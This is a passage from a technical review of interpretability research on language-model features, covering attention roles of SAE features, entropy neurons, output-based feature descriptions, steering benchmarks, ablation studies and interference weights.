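$$s_{ij}^{(h)} = \frac{q_i^{(h)} \cdot k_j^{(h)}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

Here $d_{\text{head}}$ is the number of entries in each query and key vector. A softmax then turns each feature's scores into shares that sum to 1, which imitates how a head divides its attention.

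A feature is a query specialist if, in at least one head, more than 95 per cent of its attention goes to the ten keys it attends to most. It is a key hub if, in at least one head, the ten queries that attend to it most give it more than 25 per cent of their attention on average. The definitions differ because each query divides a fixed amount of attention among keys, while a key can receive a large share from any number of queries.

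On average across layers, query specialists make up 54 per cent of features in Gemma-2-2B's larger sibling, Gemma-2-9B, 40 per cent in Gemma-2-2B and 10 per cent in Llama. Key hubs are much rarer, at 6, 3 and 1 per cent. The specialist percentages are high partly because a feature needs to qualify in only one head, and each head has few specialists. The gap between Gemma and Llama may be due more to the SAEs than to the models. Llama's dictionary has 32,768 features and each Gemma dictionary has 16,384, so a Llama feature competes with twice as many others. A larger dictionary may also split one role among several features, each too weak to qualify.

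One result suggests that the counts do reflect the models. In both Gemma models, but not in Llama, the number of specialists rises and falls every two layers. Gemma-2 alternates between layers that attend only to nearby text and layers that attend to all of it, which would explain the pattern.

Since 54 per cent of features in Gemma-2-9B are query specialists and only 26 per cent promote coherent tokens, at least 28 per cent of features must be query specialists that do not promote coherent tokens. In Gemma and in Llama's later layers, features that failed the token tests had higher attention scores on average than those that passed, though the two groups' scores overlapped a lot. In Llama's early layers, features that recognise input tokens could have the higher scores.

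A feature can fail the token tests and still be meaningful. A feature that is active throughout medical texts might promote no coherent set of tokens, but "medical text" could still be a good activation label. Liu and Deng don't measure how well activation labels describe their query specialists and key hubs, so their counts don't show how often a label misses a feature's role.

### Removing the flagged features

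To test the predictions, Liu and Deng set up to 100 flagged features per layer in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B to zero, each on the prompt that activates it most strongly. For comparison, they removed a control feature from the same layer that was active at the same position but had failed the relevant tests. The control's decoder vector had to be within 5 per cent of the length of the flagged feature's. The ranges below show how the medians vary across layers.

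| Flagged features | Effect measured | Flagged | Control | Pairs where flagged had the larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promote coherent tokens | Change in the top token's logit | 0.8–7.1 | 0.02–0.13 | 88–100% |
| Query specialists | Change in the head's attention pattern (KL divergence) | 0.010–0.246 | 0.00004–0.0017 | 93–100% |
| Key hubs | Change in average attention from later positions | 0.0001–0.0029 | 0.00001–0.0002 | 88–98% |

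KL divergence measures how much two distributions differ. The median ratio of a flagged feature's KL divergence to that of its own control ranges from 43 to 2,161 for query specialists and from 9 to 37 for key hubs. The direction of these results is consistent, so the weights contain information about what features do on real text.

The size of the ratios is less convincing, because the controls match the flagged features in decoder length but not in activation. Removing a feature subtracts its decoder vector multiplied by its activation, and the flagged feature is at its peak on the prompt, while the control only has to be active. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small disturbance, so a typical ratio of 100 for query specialists corresponds to a disturbance about ten times as large. Some of that difference could come from stronger activation. A fairer control would match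 the size of the removed vector.

Another weakness of the key hub results is that Liu and Deng report how much the attention changed but not in which direction, so the table doesn't confirm that removing a hub reduces the attention its position receives. The changes are also small, at most 0.3 percentage points, though each is an average over dozens of later positions.

### Neurons that regulate confidence

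Two papers from 2024 had already used weights to find the roles of single neurons. One of them, *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024), compared GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting weights. It found that 1 to 5 per cent of neurons had a close counterpart in the other models that was active on the same inputs. A later paper, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), reports that such neurons emerge early in training and mostly persist.

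Gurnee and colleagues then looked at what neurons write. Some late neurons promote a set of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, and others suppress such a set. The suppressing neurons become much more common at the very end of the model. They are active far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress, so a labeller who saw only the activating text would probably call a year-suppressing neuron a "years" neuron, just like one that promotes years. Year-promoting and year-suppressing neurons are real counterparts of the invented features A and D, which are active together and have opposite effects.

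Other neurons weaken the output of attention heads. Heads often direct most of their attention to the first token of the text, where there is little to copy. In the median head of one GPT-2 Medium model, the vector from that position is about 1/19 as long as the average for other tokens. A neuron that increases a head's attention to the first token therefore weakens the head's output. Gurnee and colleagues searched for such neurons by multiplying their output weights by a head's query weights and the first token's key, much as Liu and Deng later did for features. Removing the contribution of one high-scoring neuron had the predicted effect on its head.

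One neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium had weights among the largest in the model, yet it had almost no direct effect on the relative values of the logits. This was odd because training penalizes large weights, so one would expect useless ones to shrink. Gurnee and colleagues called it an entropy neuron because raising its activation increased the entropy of the model's predictions, making them more spread out and less confident.

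Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, worked out how this happens. Leaving out some details of the normalization, the logits are proportional to

$$W_U\,\frac{x + a\,w}{\|x + a\,w\|}$$

where $x$ is the rest of the residual stream, $a$ the neuron's activation and $w$ the vector it writes. If $W_U w$ is close to zero, the neuron adds nothing to the top of the fraction that the unembedding can pick up. It still makes the vector longer, so every logit shrinks by the same factor. For example, two tokens with logits of 4 and 2 have probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 if there are no others. If the vector doubles in length, the logits become 2 and 1 and the probabilities 0.73 and 0.27. The model favours the same token but is less sure of it.

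The unembedding of GPT-2 Small has about a dozen directions, out of 768, that barely affect the logits, and its entropy neurons write almost entirely into them. Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron at its average activation, once with normalization working as usual and once with its scale held constant. Holding the scale constant removed much of the effect for six entropy neurons but made no significant difference for 100 random neurons. They found entropy neurons in several model families, in models with up to 7 billion parameters. They also found neurons that move predictions towards or away from the general frequency of each token.

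Entropy neurons seem to hedge against confident mistakes. When a passage of 100 tokens appears twice in a row, GPT-2 Small becomes very confident the second time, and the entropy of its predictions falls. Keeping one entropy neuron's activation from rising above its earlier average made this fall up to 70 per cent larger. Disabling the attention heads that continue repeated text lowered the neuron's activation. The neuron therefore has an identifiable cause and effect, even though it promotes no particular set of tokens.

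Liu and Deng's four products would not detect this role, because an entropy neuron's token scores are close to zero before normalization and no attention layer follows the last MLP. Normalizing each decoder vector separately also removes the change in scale through which the neuron works.

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) reports similar units among SAE features. In layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, about 0.4 per cent of features read to a notable degree from directions that the unembedding almost ignores. The text that activated these features and the tokens they promoted were hard to interpret. Removing some of them changed the model's entropy far more than removing random features did, and the change shrank when the normalization scale was held fixed. Removing others had a negligible effect, so this pattern in the weights suggests a role but does not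 establish it.

The mechanism has also proved less uniform than it first looked. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) reports that entropy neurons in Llama-3-8B can have fairly small weights. The researchers also tested whether these neurons limit copying from the prompt. One prompt states that Kentucky's official language is Japanese and then asks for the language. Phi-1.5 answered "English", but switched to "Japanese" when the researchers fixed 12 entropy neurons at their average values. Only 0.4 per cent of answers that had come from the model's own knowledge switched in this way, compared with 0.2 per cent when random neurons were fixed instead. The effect was clearer for answers that had matched neither the prompt nor the model's own knowledge, of which 2.5 per cent switched to the prompt's version, compared with 0.3 per cent for random neurons.

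According to *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), a model's entropy neurons stay largely the same through post-training. *INTRYGUE* (2026) uses the link between these neurons and copying heads to estimate how reliable a model's answers are when it draws on retrieved documents, and notes that the earlier evidence for the link came from simple repetition. If *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) is right, the directions that entropy neurons write to may do more than adjust confidence.

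### Broad classes and role clusters

Liu and Deng's method needs no text except for the ablation checks. It also needs no language model to write labels, and it treats rarely active features the same as frequently active ones.

The main limitation is that the method covers only direct paths to the tokens and to the next attention layer. A feature that works through a later MLP, or through attention two layers on, can look as if it does nothing, and finding its role requires following longer paths. The simulated competition for attention is also unrealistic because it includes every feature in the dictionary, while perhaps a few hundred are active in practice. Liu and Deng checked that normalizing features separately hardly changes their ranking compared with not normalizing at all, but they didn't compare it with the normalization that happens on real text.

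Their classes are also much broader than role clusters. A feature counts as a "query specialist" if its links are concentrated, whichever features they lead to, so two specialists can work in different heads and attend to completely different keys. Yet a feature with 94 per cent of its attention on ten keys falls outside the class, even if a specialist has 96 per cent on the same ten. Grouping features by how concentrated their links are therefore fits neither structural nor regular equivalence.

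The scores $s_{ij}^{(h)}$ could support a finer grouping. Row $i$ of one head's table lists how strongly feature $i$ would attend to every other feature, which is a kind of role profile. Clustering the rows would group features that attend to the same keys. Liu and Deng don't try this, and with 16,384 features a single head has 268 million scores. A shorter profile may be possible. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) reports that in a well-studied circuit, a few directions in each head's weights account for most of the attention that matters. One could describe each feature by its strength along those directions, and compare features in the same head without listing all their scores.

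## What happens when single features are removed or amplified

Weights show only a feature's direct connections. Ablation and steering also show its effects through later layers, but only for the prompts and strength tested. Researchers have used both methods to check whether a feature's label predicts its effect.

### Testing a description from both sides

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh et al., 2025) tests a feature's description against both the feature's inputs and its outputs. In the input test, a language model reads the description and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The description passes if the feature's peak activation is higher, on average, in the first five. In the output test, the researchers fix the feature at a high activation and let the model continue open-ended prompts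 such as "I think". They repeat this with two random features, and a language model picks which of the three sets of texts best fits the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

The descriptions come from three methods. MaxAct produces the standard activation label. VocabProj gives a language model the tokens that the logit lens ranks highest and lowest for the feature. TokenChange amplifies the feature on 32 random passages and gives the language model the tokens whose logits change most. MaxAct needs a pass over a large body of text. VocabProj needs only one matrix multiplication, and TokenChange needs a few runs of the model.

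The table gives the percentage of features whose description passed the input test, followed by the percentage that passed the output test.

| Source of the description | Gemma-2-2B, SAEs on the residual stream | Gemma-2-2B, SAEs on the MLPs | Llama-3.1-8B, SAEs on the residual stream | Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxAct | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.4 / 35.1 | 30.3 / 71.8 | 85.6 / 36.9 |
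| VocabProj | 50.1 / 56.5 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 71.2 / 45.8 |
| TokenChange | 44.7 / 54.9 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 74.0 / 43.8 |
| All three, raw data pooled | 66.6 / 64.9 | 55.7 / 48.7 | 36.0 / 71.2 | 86.2 / 41.8 |
| All three, descriptions joined | 57.7 / 66.9 | 31.6 / 49.9 | 28.5 / 75.4 | 84.9 / 44.6 |

MaxAct scores higher than both TokenChange and VocabProj on the input test for every kind of feature, by 6 to 30 points. On the output test, the better of those two usually beats MaxAct, but only by 5 to 9 points. The exception is Llama's SAE features, where MaxAct ties with TokenChange and beats VocabProj. So activation labels carry some information about a feature's effects, and how much depends on the model and the dictionary.

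Activation labels did worst on Gemma's MLP features, where they passed the output test 35 per cent of the time, barely more often than guessing would. But TokenChange labels passed only 40 per cent of the time on the same features, even though they are based directly on the output. Many of these features may have no effect that a short phrase can describe.

Combining the methods does best in most columns. For Gemma's residual-stream features, pooling the raw data raised both scores by 8 to 10 points over the best single method, probably because the two kinds of evidence cover different halves of what a feature does. Longer descriptions may also help, because they mention more things and so give the sentences written from them more chances to contain an activating token. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest this to explain why pooled data does better on the input test than joined descriptions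 do. Labelling agents have since started to use both kinds of evidence. For example, the agent in *automating interpretability with agents 2* can look up the tokens a feature promotes and steer the feature while revising its description.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, a blog post about the same work, describes a feature in layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B that is most active on words such as "Inauguration", "Election" and "funeral", so its activation label is about events. The tokens it promotes are "week", "weekend", "day", "month" and "year". The feature apparently helps the model write phrases like "election year", which neither list would suggest alone.

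The researchers compared the MaxAct and VocabProj descriptions of 100 Gemma features by hand to see how common such cases are. The two were similar for 41 per cent of the features. For 23 per cent, the output description was a more general version of the activation label, as with "bird species" and "birdwatching". For another 23 per cent, the descriptions covered different aspects that made sense together, as with the events and the time words. For the remaining 13 per cent, the descriptions had no clear relation. The sample contains only descriptions that passed both tests, so these shares may not hold for features in general, many of which fail at least one.

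Gur-Arieh and colleagues' descriptions also don't distinguish concepts that a feature promotes from concepts that it suppresses. Their method, like activation labeling, could therefore give the same description to a neuron that promotes years and one that suppresses them.

Output descriptions can help with features that have no activation label. In some Gemma SAEs, up to 29 per cent of features are "dead", meaning that no text in the reference dataset activates them. Prompts built from the tokens that such features promote or suppress activated 62 per cent of a sample of dead residual-stream features and 9 per cent of dead MLP features. Most of the successful prompts contained only a start-of-text marker and one other token, so it isn't clear that these features do anything on ordinary text.

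### Causes and effects in vision models

Activation labels can also be wrong about what activates a feature, because the cause may be in a different place from the activation. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, studied an image model that splits each picture into patches. One feature, which they call "Despair", was most active on a patch of background floor. They traced the activation back through the model to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture, and found that the feature was active only if the picture also contained a frowning face. Attention had moved this information to the floor patch.

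Han and colleagues checked the method by starting from a blank image and adding patches back one at a time. This restored a feature's activation much better when they chose patches by tracing than when they chose highly active ones. Among the first 100 features in each layer, mismatches between the active patches and the causal ones were rare in early layers and reached about 14 per cent in layer 22. They counted mismatches by eye, so another person's counts might differ. The token on which a feature peaks may also be a poor guide to its cause in language models, but the researchers tested only images.

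In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) describe visual features from their effects. They give a vision-language model an empty image, amplify one feature in the part that processes images, and ask the model what the image shows. As with text, the best descriptions came from combining the effects of steering with the images that activate the feature most.

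### Why simple methods steered better than SAE features

If a label describes what a feature does, amplifying the feature should bring the labelled concept into the model's text. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested this at scale. They took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B, and had the instruction-tuned models answer ordinary requests while they added the matching feature's direction to the residual stream. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it included the concept ($c$), followed the instruction ($i$) and read as fluent text ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

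$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

which is low if any one of the three is low, and zero if any one is zero. An answer that repeats "baseball" forever therefore scores nothing.

SAE features averaged 0.165, while asking for the concept in the prompt averaged 0.894. Even DiffMean, a basic steering method, averaged 0.239. DiffMean subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, then adds the difference to the residual stream.

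Wu and colleagues partly blame the labels, which tend to describe single tokens and miss more abstract concepts. But one of their results suggests that better activation labels wouldn't have fixed the problem. In a second version of the test, they ignored the labels and chose the feature whose activation best separated texts with the concept from texts without it. This raised the score for detecting the concept from 0.695 to 0.917, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the steering score went from 0.165 to 0.157. Choosing features by how well they detect a concept didn't improve steering, though a modest improvement would have been hard to see because all the SAE scores were so low.

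### Choosing features by what they promote

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, reply that AxBench steered with the wrong features. They distinguish input features, which mainly respond to particular tokens, from output features, which mainly promote particular tokens. Both definitions start from $\ell$, the 20 tokens that the logit lens ranks highest for the feature. For the input score, they collect the most strongly activating token from each of 20 to 100 sentences. If $T$ is the set of these tokens, then

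$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

A feature scores highly if the tokens that activate it are also the ones its decoder direction points to. For the output score, the researchers amplify the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and look at the token from $\ell$ that ends up ranked best. If its rank is $r$, its probability $p$ and the size of the vocabulary $|V|$, then

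$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p \qquad\qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{original}}$$

For a token near the top of the ranking, the bracketed term is almost 1, so the output score is roughly the increase in the token's probability.

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of each model, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero. In the last third this pattern was reversed, and in the layers between, both scores were low. Most features scored close to zero on at least one of the two measures.

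A layer-8 feature for the word "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Moderate steering with it has no clear effect, and strong steering makes the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A layer-22 feature for "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it at the right strength produces "She saw a girl in the crowd, her hair a mess". The few features that score high on both behave more like the "primary" feature. For instance, steering with a "contact" feature fills the text with "lenses", a word that often follows "contact".

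The finding that features are rarely both types depends partly on the definitions. A feature for a broad topic would get a low input score however good its label is, because varied tokens activate it. The feature for events and time words would also score low, since it promotes different tokens from the ones that activate it. The results come only from Gemma. Llama has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, so the logit lens would probably miss many of its early input features.

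Selecting features with high output scores improved steering. The researchers counted how many of a feature's 20 tokens appeared in each steered text. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 raised the average across all layers from about 0.5 or 0.6 to between 1.1 and 1.4. Removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference. Keeping only features from later layers, regardless of score, gave an average of about 0.8, so the improvement doesn't come only from favoring later layers. This test is somewhat circular because the same 20 tokens are used to select features and to measure success, so AxBench is a more independent check.

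| Method | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| ReFT-r1 (learns one direction per concept from examples) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA (light fine-tuning) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| SAE features, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
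| SAE features, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, which is true relative to the original AxBench scores. But their own rerun without selection already scored much higher than the original, perhaps because it used different instructions. Compared with the rerun, selection multiplied the score by 1.9 in layer 20 and by 1.2 in layer 31. The comparison with other methods is also biased toward SAEs, because selection drops the concepts whose features score badly, while the scores for LoRA and ReFT-r1 come from the original benchmark and include those concepts. A feature's effect still seems to be a better guide to steering than the text that activates it, but the improvement is smaller than reported.

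### When an activation label is enough

A later reply to AxBench reports partly contrary results. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced Neuronpedia's labels with tags, such as "baseball", that people had put on their own posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums. For each feature and tag, they measured how well the feature's activity in a post predicted the tag, and kept the 50 best pairs per forum. They then steered Gemma-2-9B with these features, using the best strength for each one. In several forums, the results were about as good as LoRA's, though worse than prompting.

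Their method also filtered features by output score, but leaving this filter out made only a modest difference. Features chosen only because they were active on posts about a topic also tended to make the model write about that topic. Jørgensen and Hansen call this surprising, since a feature can correlate with a topic without causing the model to write about it.

Selection by activation worked here but failed in AxBench, plausibly because AxBench fixed the concept first and then looked for the best feature, even if none fitted well. Jørgensen and Hansen started from the closest matches between features and tags, and ignored the rest. Their tags are also broad topics that a model can easily work into an answer. So when a feature matches a broad topic very closely, its activation label may well describe its effect too. This provides little evidence about the remaining features, and none about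 operations like copying, which don't have a topic.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also reports that choosing the features most correlated with a behaviour does not give the best possible steering. Its experiments cover several steering methods and tasks. The paper suggests adding related features whose directions are similar to that of a classifier trained to detect the behaviour, because an SAE may split one concept among several features.

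All of this evidence is limited because steering pushes features far beyond their normal range. The output score adds ten times the strongest activation of any feature on the prompt. In AxBench, every method made the model worse at following instructions as the strength increased, and Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage". Strong steering shows what a direction can make the model write, which may be quite different from what the feature contributes at ordinary strength. This matters especially when researchers steer features labelled "deception" to learn whether a model uses them to deceive.

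### Removing one feature in many contexts

Ablation takes away only what a feature had actually added, so it stays closer to the model's normal operation. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same feature in up to 64 different contexts and asked whether the output changed in the same way each time. For feature $j$ in context $c$, the change is

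$$\Delta_j^{(c)} = \phi^{(c)}(\bar{h} - z_j d_j) - \phi^{(c)}(\bar{h})$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of the residual stream, $z_j$ is the feature's activation, $d_j$ is its decoder direction, and $\phi^{(c)}$ is all the later layers, which turn the residual stream into logits. Removing the feature always moves the residual stream along the same line, but the later layers combine that change with everything else in the context, so the logits can change in a different direction each time.

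Both runs use the SAE's reconstruction, because comparing a reconstruction without the feature to the original activations would mix the effect of removing the feature with the SAE's own errors. But both runs then contain those errors, so the effect is measured in a slightly altered model and may differ from the feature's effect in the intact one.

Each context yields one vector of logit changes, and together these vectors form a cloud. To see whether they agree, the researchers scale each one to length 1 and average the similarity over all pairs:

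$$C_{\text{ray}} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq k} v_i \cdot v_k$$

Here $v_i$ is the scaled vector for context $i$ and $n$ is the number of contexts. A value near 1 means that removing the feature always has the same kind of effect. A low value could mean several things, because if, for example, half of the effects are exactly opposite to the other half, the average is close to zero even though all of them lie on one line. Further tests therefore check for opposite effects on one line, a few separate directions, or a space of a few dimensions. A set of effects with none of these patterns counts as diffuse if it clearly spreads over many dimensions, and as undefined if no test supports any description.

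The experiments compare two kinds of feature, named by analogy with values and pointers in programming. A value-like feature is tied to a fixed piece of information, such as the fact that Paris is in France. A pointer-like feature supports an operation on whatever the prompt supplies, such as copying a word. A feature's group depends on the task the researchers used to find it.

The value-like features come from a test about cities. The researchers searched for a small set of features that one could swap between prompts to make the model place Paris in Japan, while leaving facts such as its language unchanged. For the pointer-like features, they used four tasks:

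- finding an earlier copy of a random word sequence and repeating the word that followed it
- giving the label that the prompt had assigned to a set of trigger words
- completing rules about invented words, such as "Every storpist is a"
- translating a word after a few examples

Translation is a mixed case because the prompt sets the language but the model has to know the word. In each task, the researchers kept features that were active on at least 90 per cent of the examples the model got right. These features also had to be active on at least 90 per cent of the queries in at least 90 per cent of the prompt families.

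This left between 4 and 78 features per task and dictionary. Some served more than one task. In one of the three dictionaries, the overlap between the sets for sequence copying (5 features) and trigger words (9) implies that they shared four features. No feature was both pointer-like and value-like.

In that same dictionary, removing the nine trigger-word features together at the last position of the prompt cut accuracy from 100 per cent to 18.4 per cent. Accuracy started at 100 per cent because the tests used only examples that the model had answered correctly. Removing nine control features with similar activity left accuracy at 93.6 per cent on average. In all 12 combinations of task and dictionary, removing the chosen features lowered accuracy more than removing the controls did, but the drop was only 4.3 points for sequence copying in one dictionary, compared with 82.1 points for invented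 rules in another. These tests removed whole sets, so they don't show that every feature in a set was necessary.

### Few features have one consistent effect

The next table counts the clouds by shape. The pointer-like column adds up all four tasks and all three dictionaries, so a feature that serves two tasks is counted twice. The value-like columns include only features with at least eight usable contexts. The names at the top refer to three ways of keeping an SAE sparse.

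| Shape of the effects | Pointer-like, all | Value-like, ReLU | Value-like, TopK | Value-like, Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefined | 159 | 4,760 | 441 | 759 |
| Diffuse | 74 | 1,860 | 277 | 452 |
| A few dimensions | 3 | 1,078 | 424 | 530 |
| One direction | 3 | 5 | 14 | 6 |
| One line with both signs, or several directions | 0 | 12 | 11 | 3 |
| Total | 239 | 7,715 | 1,167 | 1,750 |

Of the 239 pointer-like selections, the method could map the shape of only 80, and 74 of those (93 per cent) were diffuse. Depending on the dictionary, 14 to 36 per cent of value-like features had effects that stayed within a few dimensions. Excluding the undefined cases, 38 to 63 per cent of value-like features were diffuse.

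Effects in a single direction were rare everywhere, and only 25 of more than 10,000 value-like features had one. Even a feature for a simple fact, such as a city's country, usually changes the output in several ways. Hoang and colleagues suggest that removing a "France" feature might make the names of other countries more likely on one prompt and affect words about language on another.

This complicates any method that sums up a feature's effect in one list of tokens, as VocabProj does. It also raises doubts about the output score, which comes from a single neutral prompt. These doubts may be smaller for late features, because fewer layers follow them and their effects have less opportunity to change with the context. Hoang and colleagues studied only the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, near the middle of the model, where Arad and colleagues found low scores of both types.

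The contrast between the two groups also calls for caution because the researchers selected them differently. They chose value-like features by intervening on them, but chose pointer-like features for being active on nearly every example of a task. Features active that often may have scattered effects for reasons unrelated to copying or looking things up. Two thirds of the pointer-like selections also have no defined shape. All the results come from artificial prompts and one small model, and larger models could give different results.

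### Shared operations without shared outputs

Still, there is reason to expect diffuse effects from a pointer-like feature. A feature that helps the model copy plays the same role across prompts, but it has to raise the logit of "apple" on one prompt and of "car" on another.

Grouping features by output alone will miss some shared roles, although this is an inference that Hoang and colleagues didn't test. If one feature's effect on the output can point in different directions on different prompts, so can the effects of two features that perform the same operation. Someone who compares the two on different prompts, or by the tokens they promote, might conclude that they have nothing in common. Structural equivalence similarly separates two copying features that regular equivalence would put together. The groups found by output alone will tend to consist of features that promote a fixed set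 of words.

Activation labels don't necessarily have the same weakness. The pointer-like features were found because they were active across prompts that shared an operation but few words. However, the researchers had to design those prompts with the operation in mind, whereas ordinary labelling uses whatever text activates a feature most strongly.

Comparing two features on the same prompts would avoid part of the problem, since both would be working with the same word. One could also compare the later features they drive instead of the final tokens, because two features might feed the same copying mechanism even if the copied word differs each time.

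## Whether a feature's downstream connections predict its effect

*Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, a 2026 note by Goel, Kauvar and Turner at Anthropic, compares features by the later features they drive. It begins with two features that are both active on the word "green". Both are in the middle layers, activate most strongly on code that mentions the colour, and promote tokens related to green, so a labeller would have little reason to distinguish them.

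The researchers asked the model for the colour of grass in one word. Both features were active on the same token of the prompt, but inhibiting one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the other changed nothing.

Their connections suggest why. The first feature drives features for naming colours in several languages and in code, including one that makes the model output "green". The second drives features that predict the next digits of a hex code, the notation web pages use for colours, and features that detect the syntax around such codes. So Goel and colleagues asked the model for the hex value of green. This time, inhibiting the second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

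Like the invented month-name features, these real features share a label but have different effects. Here the downstream connections also suggested a prompt on which the apparently useless feature would matter. The researchers don't report whether inhibiting the colour-naming feature also changes the hex answer. If it does, the two roles overlap more than the example suggests.

### Large weights between features that never meet

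A feature's largest virtual weights don't always make clear what it drives. Ameisen and colleagues listed them for a feature that makes an 18-layer model say the name of a game, and many of the features at the top of the list had no clear connection with games.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, attribute such links to a shortage of dimensions. A residual stream with 1,000 dimensions can hold only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but a dictionary can hold millions of features, so their directions have to overlap. For example, if three arrows of length 1 lie in a plane and point as far apart as possible, each pair still has a dot product of −0.5. A virtual weight is a dot product, so an overlap produces a weight even if the model has no use for it. These unwanted links are called interference weights. Training can leave one in place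 between two features that are never active together.

Olah and colleagues trained a toy network twice from different random starts. The useful weights were clearly positive both times, but the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other, as one would expect if they were accidents.

Ameisen and colleagues looked for the same problem in their 18-layer model. They took 1,000 features that are active on addition problems and checked which of their links joined features that were ever active together in about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest positive weights, a significant share joined features that were never active together. Some of those pairs might be active together in rarer text, so this doesn't prove interference.

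*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes a harmful weight in a one-layer model. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to any output token goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so this weight can only make predictions worse. But the same model has a feature for Chinese text whose largest weights are sensible. Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size, so ignoring the small ones doesn't separate them.

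One way to avoid interference is to study only features active in a narrow domain. Ameisen and colleagues did this for sums of two numbers below 100, and most of the remaining links made sense. For instance, features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" drive features for saying a number that ends in 5. The researchers had mistaken a "6 + 9" feature for one that represents sums ending in 5 when they relied on the text examples alone. But restricting the domain requires knowing in advance which domain matters.

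### Weighting each link by co-activation

For features in general, Ameisen and colleagues proposed target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA), which Goel and colleagues used to rank downstream features. It multiplies the virtual weight by a measure of how active the source is when the target is active:

$$\mathrm{TWERA}_{s \to t} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s\,a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\; w_{s \to t}$$

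Here $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the activations of the source and target on the same token, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over a large body of text. The fraction is the source's average activation, weighted by the target's activation on each token. If the two features are never active together, the fraction and the score are both zero.

In an invented example, a "green" feature has activations of 4, 2, 0 and 0 on four tokens. The table shows its links to five later features.

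| Later feature | Virtual weight | Later feature's activations | Fraction | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say "green" | 0.5 | 3, 1, 0, 1 | 2.8 | 1.40 |
| Text about plants | 0.1 | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 4.0 | 0.40 |
| Colour words in French | 0.3 | 0, 1, 0, 3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Arabic script | 2.0 | 0, 0, 5, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Say "red" | −3.0 | 0, 0, 0, 2 | 0 | 0 |

For the "say green" feature, the products of the two activations are 12, 2, 0 and 0, which average 3.5. The feature's own activation averages 1.25. Dividing 3.5 by 1.25 gives 2.8, and multiplying by the weight of 0.5 gives 1.4. The Arabic-script feature has the largest positive weight, but its result is 0 because it is never active on the same token as the source.

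When Ameisen and colleagues re-sorted the game feature's links this way, many more of them made sense. Another "say a game name" feature and one for ultimate frisbee stayed on the list, and many unrelated features dropped off.

The invented table also shows two weaknesses that Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge. The plant feature has a third of the French feature's weight but outranks it because it is active on the token where the source is strongest. In their data, many extremely small weights also received high scores. TWERA can therefore fail to distinguish the features that a source drives from those that are merely active at the same time. Golimblevskaia and colleagues add that the ranking is sensitive to the text used to compute the averages.

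The other weakness is that the score can miss suppression. The source might keep "say red" inactive on the first two tokens, which would make this one of its most important links, but the score is zero because the two are never active together. Suppression matters for a feature in Turner and colleagues' model that is active on line breaks. Some of its most important inputs are negative weights from spaces and similar tokens, which help keep it from activating in the wrong place.

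Like the virtual weights it is based on, TWERA leaves out attention. If a feature is active on "grass" and the model answers several tokens later, attention has to carry the feature's influence to the later token. The feature's list of downstream features can then show only what it drives before attention does so.

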